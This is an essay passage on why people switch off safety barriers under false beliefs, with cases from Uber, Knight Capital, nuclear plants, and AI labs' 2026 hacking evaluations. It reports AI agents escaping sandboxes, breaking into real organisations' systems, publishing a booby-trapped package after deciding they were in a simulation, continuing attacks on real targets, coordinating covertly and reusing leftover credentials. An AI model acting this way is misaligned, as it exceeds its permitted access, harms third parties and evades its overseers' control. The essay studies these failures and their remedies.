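Uber knew what it had switched off, so its staff had not misread a setting. If they held a false belief, it was about the operator, who was the remaining barrier.

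Uber had some evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos from inside its cars and found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. A manager could have taken the 18 cases as proof that the checks worked, or as a sign that many others went unnoticed.

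The NTSB's finding concerns how Uber managed risk, and does not show what individual engineers believed about the operators. Whatever they believed, the conflict between the two systems might have led them to the same decision. After the crash, however, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radars' frequency, and it left Volvo's systems on when it resumed testing in December 2018. It may have done this because it had learned how much it needed the extra protection, but it was also under heavy pressure because Arizona had suspended its tests there.

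### Knight Capital: the repair that made things worse

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The company lost more than $460 million. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

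The program, known as a router, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had just installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. All eight still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Some of the new orders carried a marker that started the new code on the seven updated servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth. An earlier change had separated Power Peg from the counter that showed when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

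Staff tried to fix the problem while the market was open. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC's order does not state why they did this, but they probably blamed the new code because the trouble began the day it came into use. Undoing the latest change is often sensible when software fails, but here the new code had kept Power Peg from running. Removing it resembled the mistake at Three Mile Island, where a wrong diagnosis led the crew to cut off water that the reactor needed. Removing the code was not a bypass in the usual sense, because nobody had designed it as a protective barrier.

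Knight had information that could have led to the right diagnosis. From about 08:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Senior staff could see an unusually large position building up in one account, but their monitoring program could not stop orders, gave no automatic alerts, and did not display the account's $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order once the account exceeded it.

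Better evidence of a shared false belief comes from before the accident. In 2011, Knight's compliance, business and technology staff concluded that its controls met an SEC rule on preventing erroneous orders. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The following March, eight senior employees signed statements about the controls for the chief executive. According to the SEC, all eight believed that Knight complied with the rule.

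### Anthropic: the open connection

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In one common test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a computer on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The company switches off filters that would block the model's attacks, because they would hide how capable it is. It relies on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from real systems, to contain the attacks.

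Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs involved three models, and the earliest dated from April. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that helps to evaluate AI models.

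Anthropic had deliberately left off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses to prevent misuse of its public models, though the models still had their safety training. It writes that testing this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the safeguards would have blocked what the models did.

Both companies thought the environment had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them, which neither noticed until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic does not say whether each company thought the other had closed the connection or whether they understood their arrangements differently.

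The same false belief also weakened the models' own restraint, because Anthropic's instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access. One model, Mythos 5, reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real computers. This was a common-cause failure, since one mistake about internet access undermined both the isolation and the model's safety training.

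Correct instructions might not have prevented every incident. Another model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack even after recognising in its reasoning that the target was real. A third, experimental model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, which suggests that it would not have knowingly tested the models with the connection open. If it had discovered the connection earlier, it would probably have closed it and kept testing without filters, because filters would have defeated the purpose of the tests. The false belief therefore explains why Anthropic thought testing without filters was safe, rather than why it wanted them off.

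A sandbox can have an open connection for months without anyone noticing, because most runs never use it to attack a real system. The six runs were about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Someone reading 1,000 random records would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Checking every possible route to the internet before testing would have been far more effective, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could have revealed the problem sooner.

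The evidence about what people believed comes from Anthropic, which would look worse if it had knowingly run unfiltered attacks on an open network than if there had been a misunderstanding. Irregular took part in the review but was also responsible for the test environments. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Even so, this case closely fits the industrial pattern. The staff knew that one barrier was off and accepted this because they wrongly believed another was in place. Similarly, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon removed the heavy mud from their well because they trusted the cement to seal it.

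### OpenAI: isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had run the test without its usual classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

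OpenAI had given these agents no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through an internal service that had security flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI describes its controls as a balance between security and usefulness, "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Anthropic had been wrong about whether its test environment was connected to the internet, while OpenAI overestimated how well its isolation would hold against these models.

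OpenAI also had several warnings:

- In late May, agents in other work reached the internet through the software service, and an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
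- On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found.

The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

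OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have falsely believed that the sandbox would confine the agents to the internal network. Or they may have understood the risk and decided that it was small, or not worth stopping the test for. An alert could also have seemed normal during a hacking test, since the agents are supposed to attack computers.

The decision to resume on 7 July is also open to interpretation. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a service inside the research network. The responders had repaired the flaws they knew about and presumably thought this was enough, but OpenAI does not report what they believed. The case therefore fits the pattern only in part, because OpenAI relied on the sandbox when it left the classifiers off, but some of its staff had evidence that the sandbox was not working as intended.

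The safeguards that were off might have made a large difference. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Some of these results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models.

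Three outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour in a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board.

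According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the advice of 27 June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July, so the best evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided on those days is the company's own account.

### What does a stop control have to reach?

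A stop control is a way to halt a running system immediately. On a machine with one motor, it may only have to cut the power. An AI agent can start other programs, hand work to other agents, schedule jobs for later and obtain passwords, and all of these can outlast the program the user sees.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has started two helper agents and scheduled a batch of payments for midnight on another server. At 22:00 an employee notices that the agent is paying the wrong suppliers and presses "stop". The agent's window closes, so the employee goes home. But the button stops only the main program. The helpers keep making payments, and the scheduled batch goes out at midnight.

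OpenAI's response in July shows how much a real shutdown can involve:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Running copies of the hacking test, six computing units and 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and 311 storage areas used for messages |
| 20 July | The ability to start the test again, and the research environment's access to the software service |
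| By 23 July | All known work using the family of research models |
| 25 July | All training and use of the research model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic |

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with this family of models was shut down, but they found and shut down another version six days later. Anyone who relied on the first report would have wrongly believed that the shutdown was complete, even though the staff who made the report may have been careful.

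Credentials can also keep working after an agent is shut down. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material left in storage by earlier agents, whose runs had been ended, and used it to regain administrator access. To stop an agent completely, responders may have to cancel its passwords and keys, search for copies, and check for accounts it created.

The company cannot undo some effects itself. The agents had also collected Hugging Face credentials, which Hugging Face had to replace. In Anthropic's case, stopping Mythos 5 could not have withdrawn the package it had published. The public software registry's security systems removed it after about an hour.

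OpenAI is developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It wants responders to be able to stop tests "quickly and conclusively", which suggests they could not reliably do so in July.

### How can people overrate a stop control?

People have to notice a problem and decide to act before they press a stop button. Someone who has pressed one and seen an agent halt within a second may overlook this delay and think that the button limits any accident to a second's work. Suppose the payment agent makes 20 payments a minute. The staff take 15 minutes to notice the mistake and 10 minutes to agree to stop, and the command takes another 5 minutes to reach every program. By then the agent has made 600 payments. Even if the command took effect instantly, the agent would have made 500.

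A manager who expects the stop button to limit the damage to a few payments might decide that individual payments don't need approval. This would be the same mistake as switching off a filter in the false belief that a sandbox is closed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports removing a safeguard because it trusted a stop control too much, so there is no evidence that this mistake contributed to the 2026 incidents.

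A stop control also depends on good information about the system. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but not which code was causing it. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router, and the SEC concluded that they needed such guidance. At OpenAI, the staff on call on 27 June apparently could have stopped the test but saw no need to.

Stopping a system halfway can cause harm too. Cutting all power to a self-driving car on a motorway would leave it without steering or a controlled way to pull over, and an interrupted payment program might pay some suppliers again when it restarts. Staff who know about such problems may hesitate to press the stop button, so they may use it late in an emergency even if it worked in tests.

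### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to understand its abilities and limits and remain aware that they may rely on it too much.

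This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

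Article 14 does not list what the stop button has to halt. If an agent's helpers keep making payments after someone presses the button, the agent has hardly come to a halt in a safe state, but a developer might test only the main program and conclude that the button meets the requirement. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they confirmed that each control worked without asking what it would leave running.

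Dobbe cites critics who argue that laws relying on human oversight have provided only shallow protection and can leave frontline staff to take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented. A stop button may have this effect if the person responsible for it cannot see what the system is doing or has no authority to halt it.

Article 14 would probably not have covered the 2026 hacking tests even if it had been in force, because the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. Companies are most likely to run a model without its usual filters during that period.

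## What prevents or exposes such beliefs?

A remedy has to correct the specific belief that is wrong. For example, a warning light showing that a tank's cut-off is bypassed would help a crew that thinks the cut-off is on, but not a crew that knows the cut-off is off and believes it only protects a vent filter. Researchers have tested some remedies for teams in experiments, but the evidence for most technical remedies comes from accident reports and engineers' estimates.

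### Giving the reason with the limit

If people misunderstand what a limit is for, the obvious correction is to write the reason beside the number. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984), the psychologists David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught people to work a panel of switches and lights. Some learned the steps by rote. Others first learned how the device worked inside, from an explanation that presented it as a weapon system from Star Trek. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them better, and were more likely to find a shorter way of doing things. That last tendency could be a drawback in a plant where the shorter way skips a barrier.

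US nuclear regulations require applicants for a reactor licence to summarise the reasons for the plant's technical limits. The rule predates the Three Mile Island accident, so written reasons alone did not protect that crew. Their training had stressed the danger of overfilling the pressuriser.

The written reason can also be wrong or incomplete. The maker of the Buncefield switch gave users a misleading explanation of what the padlock was for. The Chernobyl procedures gave a real reason for the reactivity margin but left out a more important one. A useful note would therefore list everything known to depend on the limit and name someone to ask before making an exception.

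The best field evidence for this remedy is the warning after Buncefield, which led other users to fit the padlock. No study appears to have measured how many bypasses such explanations prevent.

### Showing which barriers are off

A status display shows operators that a barrier they believe is working has been switched off. US rules for nuclear plants call for "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems". The NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984), a letter to a plant in Louisiana, traces the requirement to an engineering standard that covers systems people have deliberately made inoperable.

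After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered extending this requirement to older plants. It had no measurements of how much a display would help, so it assumed that operators would make about 2% fewer errors on average. At a typical pressurised water reactor, that reduction would prevent about one core melt in 1.15 million years of operation. Installing the display would cost about $644,500 per plant. The NRC acknowledged that the true benefit could be very different, and closed the matter without new requirements.

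Pacific Northwest Laboratory reviewed how US plants kept track of their safety systems. Its article *Safety system status monitoring* reports shortcomings even in some displays and procedures that plants had introduced to meet existing guidelines.

A display can also create a false belief if it shows the wrong thing. The lamp at Three Mile Island showed whether the relief valve had received an electrical signal to open, so it went out while the valve was stuck open. The NRC later required plants to show the position of the valve itself. At Buncefield, a display would have had to sense the switch's lever, because a light wired to the alarm circuit might have shown nothing wrong.

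### Bypass permits

A bypass permit makes someone ask what will replace a barrier while it is off. IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, and HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* treats the British edition as good practice. According to Instrumentation Tools, a website for engineers, the standard lets a plant keep running with a safety device in bypass only after a hazard analysis of the temporary protections that take its place (compensating measures). Kenexis, a safety consultancy, adds in its discussion of the standard that every bypass needs a time limit.

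A common compensating measure is to have an operator watch the process and act if necessary. HSE gives a typical assumption that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action on 1 demand in 10. With exceptional care, the figure might be as low as 1 in 100. Suppose a tank's cut-off fails on 1 demand in 100 and is needed once every ten years on average. The table shows the approximate chance of an overflow:

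| Period | Cut-off working | Cut-off bypassed, operator watching | Cut-off bypassed, nobody watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 in 1,100,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 week | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 520 |
| 1 year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

The time limit matters most here, because even a poor substitute is tolerable for one shift. But if the supervisor wrongly thinks an operator is watching, the risk is ten times the level on which the permit is based.

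AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) recommends a timer that restores an interlock automatically, so that nobody has to remember to do it. It also recommends controlling the keys and passwords needed for a bypass, and checking any substitute device before relying on it. In the storage tank example, that check would have uncovered the muted alarm. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from AIChE's process safety centre, adds that staff should reassess a bypass lasting many hours, because plant conditions may have changed.

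A permit also needs an owner who tells other people about the bypass. The Energy Institute's *Bypassing safety controls*, a leaflet for industrial workers, describes two workers who switched off a gas alarm after their personal detectors showed safe levels. Later that day, two other people entered the area and their detectors sounded. The first pair's readings may have been correct, but the alarm was also meant to protect people who came later.

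The person who signs a permit can defeat its purpose. AIChE warns that time pressure can lead to a "seems OK to proceed" attitude. An approver is a better check if the permit requires one fact from another source. At Sterigenics, a permit could have required a gas measurement as well as the maintenance staff's word. Permits are standard practice, but no one seems to have published a comparison of accident rates with and without them.

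### What changed after Wootton Bassett?

West Coast Railways, which ran the steam train that passed the red signal in 2015, now fits numbered seals to the warning and protection systems on its locomotives. Staff check and record the seals before a locomotive enters service, according to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2017), a letter from the rail regulator, ORR, to the accident investigators. A crew may still be able to break a seal, but it is much harder to do so undetected.

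The company also began to download its data recorders routinely. It had previously checked them once a year, so faults built up and recordings were often missing when investigators needed them. In 2016 it made 301 downloads, covering all its drivers, and checked them for violations as well as equipment faults. Staff followed up late responses to the warning horn and cases where a driver forgot to switch off the TPWS protection system for a shunting movement.

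These measures expose crews who override the brakes, whatever those crews believe. Crews do not learn from these measures alone that the valve for one system also disables the other. The measures also do not stop every knowing violation. The fireman near Doncaster overrode TPWS in October 2015, after the downloads had begun that May.

A consultancy, Risktec, made eleven recommendations about the company's managers, including training in safety and incident investigation. After an audit and an inspection, the regulator judged the company comparable with good performers in the industry, but the letter gives no before-and-after count of how often crews overrode the brakes.

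Other changes took longer. Investigators had found errors in the temporary speed restriction that set off the first warning. Network Rail, which runs the track, found that local staff had not been following its standards for such restrictions, and two years after the incident it was still revising its plan to correct this. New industry standards for heritage trains appeared in December 2017, and Stewart (2018), in *RAIB Report*, reports that operators have since adopted them.

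### Testing the barrier in place

A test can correct a false belief that a barrier works, but it may also disable the barrier. The Buncefield technicians saw the switch trip and then left its lever in a position that prevented the switch from tripping again. At Three Mile Island, two valves in the emergency feedwater lines were closed when the accident began, possibly since a test two days before. The NRC's reforms after the accident included procedures for verifying that staff had carried out operating tasks correctly.

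Suppose a safety switch develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If technicians test it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of about six months, so the switch is out of action about 5% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.4%. But if technicians leave the switch disabled after 1 test in 20, and nobody notices until the next test, this mistake alone puts it out of action 5% of the time, however often they test it.

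A separate check after the technician has put everything back would catch that mistake. At Buncefield, anyone who knew that the switch depended on the padlock could have found the error just by looking at the lever.

### Can one action remove several barriers?

On 13 March 1993, a technician at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant restarted a computer to clear flashing trouble lights. The next day an engineer discovered that the restart had disabled a backup system for shutting down the reactor. The technician was trying to fix the equipment and may not have known that the backup depended on it.

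Designers try to find such connections by listing each possible failure and working out its effects, but these analyses can miss some. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-81* (1997) warned plants about control systems in which a single failure that the original analysis had missed could defeat a safety function. An analyst can extend the method to beliefs by asking which barriers a crew would switch off if it thought, for example, that the level gauge was right and the cut-off was faulty. If the crew would switch off all of them, it should not be able to do so with one key or one signature.

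Removing the reason for the bypass is better still. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) uses a ranking of safety measures that puts eliminating the hazard first, and places alarms and other engineering controls above procedures and training. It cites a 2022 study by Dyreborg and colleagues that supports the ranking. In line with this ranking, AIChE advises choosing safeguards that crews don't have to bypass during start-up, and installing enough of them that technicians can repair one without losing all protection.

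### Do more barriers make a system safer?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly affects other parts. A new safety device adds parts and more ways for them to interact. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers had added pieces of metal at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

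The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which documents dangerous incidents in a US command system with an apparently excellent record. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways backups can backfire: they may share a hidden cause of failure, people may leave a task to each other, and an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. The last two resemble the false belief that another barrier is working.

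Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some hazardous operations, such as flying from aircraft carriers, run for years with very few serious accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the traits that the psychologist Karl Weick found in such organisations, including redundancy, constant training, and letting people on the spot make decisions within a strong shared safety culture. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. Aircraft in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the sailor's commanders honoured him for speaking up.

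This reply shows that accidents can be rare, but not how much each trait helps prevent them. The researchers picked organisations with good records, and a good record is weak evidence of safety when serious accidents are rare. A strong shared culture could also spread a false belief as easily as a true one.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two sides by considering time. On this account, a high-reliability organisation resists practical drift and can handle most incidents while its habits last. If it has drifted far enough, its people may face an emergency in a system they no longer understand, and Perrow's theory then applies. The account is plausible but hard to use in advance, because an organisation may not know how far it has drifted.

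### Lion Air: when switching it off was right

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a faulty sensor. An automatic function called MCAS was designed to push the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The sensor wrongly indicated that they did, so MCAS kept doing so. The captain switched off the electric trim system through which MCAS acted, and the crew adjusted the trim by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

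The next day the same fault occurred on the same aircraft with a different crew, who did not switch off the trim system. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A flat ban on disabling automatic protection would have forbidden the action that saved the first flight. The first crew also lacked an accurate mental model of the system, because Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. They succeeded by following an existing checklist for unwanted trim movement, which they could use without knowing the cause.

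But Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain's maintenance log entry left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the cut-out switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew had this information. A rule that lets crews disable a protection should also require them to report it.

### Procedures based on symptoms

US nuclear plants adopted a similar approach after Three Mile Island. Before the accident, operators had to decide what had gone wrong and then follow the procedure for that event, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong procedure. The new procedures started from symptoms and vital functions, such as whether the core was getting enough cooling. They also corrected the false belief behind the accident, that the pressuriser level alone showed whether there was enough water, by requiring operators to check that the water was safely below its boiling point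 before they cut the emergency injection.

*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report written after the accident, concluded that the approach could "in theory" produce effective guidelines. It also cautioned that different accidents can share the same symptoms, so operators who watch only a few functions may not recognize which accident they are dealing with.

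Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied crews using detailed symptom-based procedures. In several cases the procedures did not fully cover the situation, and crews coped by working out for themselves what was happening. Symptom-based procedures reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis, but operators still need a good mental model for situations the procedure writers did not foresee.

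The NRC also required a shift technical adviser, an engineer who could assess an accident without having to operate the controls. According to the NRC's *Task I.A*, the wider aim was to make shift crews more capable, with enough qualified people on duty at all times. The adviser resembles the outsiders in David Woods's simulator study, who spotted wrong diagnoses that the crews had missed.

An adviser who spends every shift with the same crew may gradually come to see the plant as they do. In 1985 the NRC also allowed plants to combine the job with that of a senior operator, which put engineering knowledge closer to the controls but made the adviser less independent. US plants have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but so much else has changed that nobody can say how much of this is due to the advisers.

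### Appointed and sincere dissenters

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against its plan. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments. He found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In most of these experiments, people worked on business problems rather than on a live process.

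The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing devil's advocate was enough. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues found that people produced more and better solutions when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate, even if the advocate was known to believe the view being argued. A related study found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

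The two sets of findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no organised criticism, while Nemeth compared them with real critics. An appointed critic is therefore probably better than none. But a crew that has heard and dismissed an appointed critic may become more confident in a false belief, especially if everyone knows the criticism is a formality.

Sincere dissent helps even when the dissenter is also wrong. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave groups a problem and gave each member only some of the facts, as in the Stasser and Titus experiment. Groups whose members began with different opinions found the best answer more often than groups that began in agreement, even when no member had started with the right one. Part of the reason was that they discussed the facts more thoroughly.

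A manager can ask each person to write down their diagnosis before the discussion starts, since people cannot be ordered to disagree sincerely. If all the answers match, the manager can bring in someone who trained elsewhere. The outsider may also need the authority to stop the work, because on the Deepwater Horizon the engineer in Houston left the decision to the people on the rig.

### Training crews to speak up

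Airlines developed crew resource management around 1980, after accidents in which someone in the cockpit noticed a danger but did not get the captain to act. It trains crews to share information, divide work and challenge each other. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge, but too little evidence to judge effects on the organisation or over the long term.

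*Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (2008), a broader analysis by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, found that team training had a moderate effect, explaining 12% to 19% of the variation in outcomes such as what teams knew and how well they performed.

Evidence about actual harm comes from US veterans' hospitals, which taught surgical teams to hold briefings and challenge each other. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), Julia Neily and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell by 18% at 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% at 34 hospitals that had not yet had it. The researchers did not assign the hospitals at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

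This training helps when one person has a doubt or a missing fact. None of these studies tested a crew whose members all misunderstood a barrier in the same way.

### Which remedies have AI developers adopted?

AI developers have adopted several of these remedies since 2025. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called for safety case reviews before the company releases models with certain dangerous capabilities and before some large internal uses.

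A safety case requires people to write down their assumptions, such as "this test environment has no internet connection", so a reader can ask for the evidence. But if everyone preparing it believes an assumption, they may not check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and had treated the work as paperwork.

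Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this error because the people who write them look for evidence that the system is safe. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that there was very little risk of its models carrying out sabotage, and it published the report with a review by the outside evaluator METR. METR accepted the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument, which suggests that it had not simply adopted the company's view.

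Change control means reviewing and testing a change before it takes effect. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, the measures it listed included stricter change management and a rule that two people must authorise access to a model's core files. Those measures mainly protect against theft. OpenAI lets developers choose a dated version of its moderation classifier, so that an upgrade does not silently change what a threshold does.

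A developer could also run the same test examples after every change to a model or filter. The examples would have to include a severe harm that sounds mild, such as the dangerous cleaning advice. There is little public information on how often companies do this.

Outside evaluators have corrected at least one such mistaken impression. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product had other protections, but the evaluators combined them with a way of hijacking the agent and got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

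An outside company does not always bring an independent view. Irregular, which provided the environments for Anthropic's 2026 hacking tests, shared Anthropic's false belief that the environments had no internet access.

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see decisions that visitors miss, such as the advice to let a test continue after an alert. But they could also come to share the staff's assumptions, as a shift technical adviser can after becoming one of the crew, particularly if they learn how a system works only from the people they are supposed to check. The commitments are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

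Unlike these measures, a direct check can automatically test a belief that everyone involved shares, even if nobody doubts it. For example, before each hacking test, a program inside the sandbox could try to reach the internet by every known route, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. This would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests. It would not have caught the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, so OpenAI would also have needed staff ready to stop the test at the first alert.
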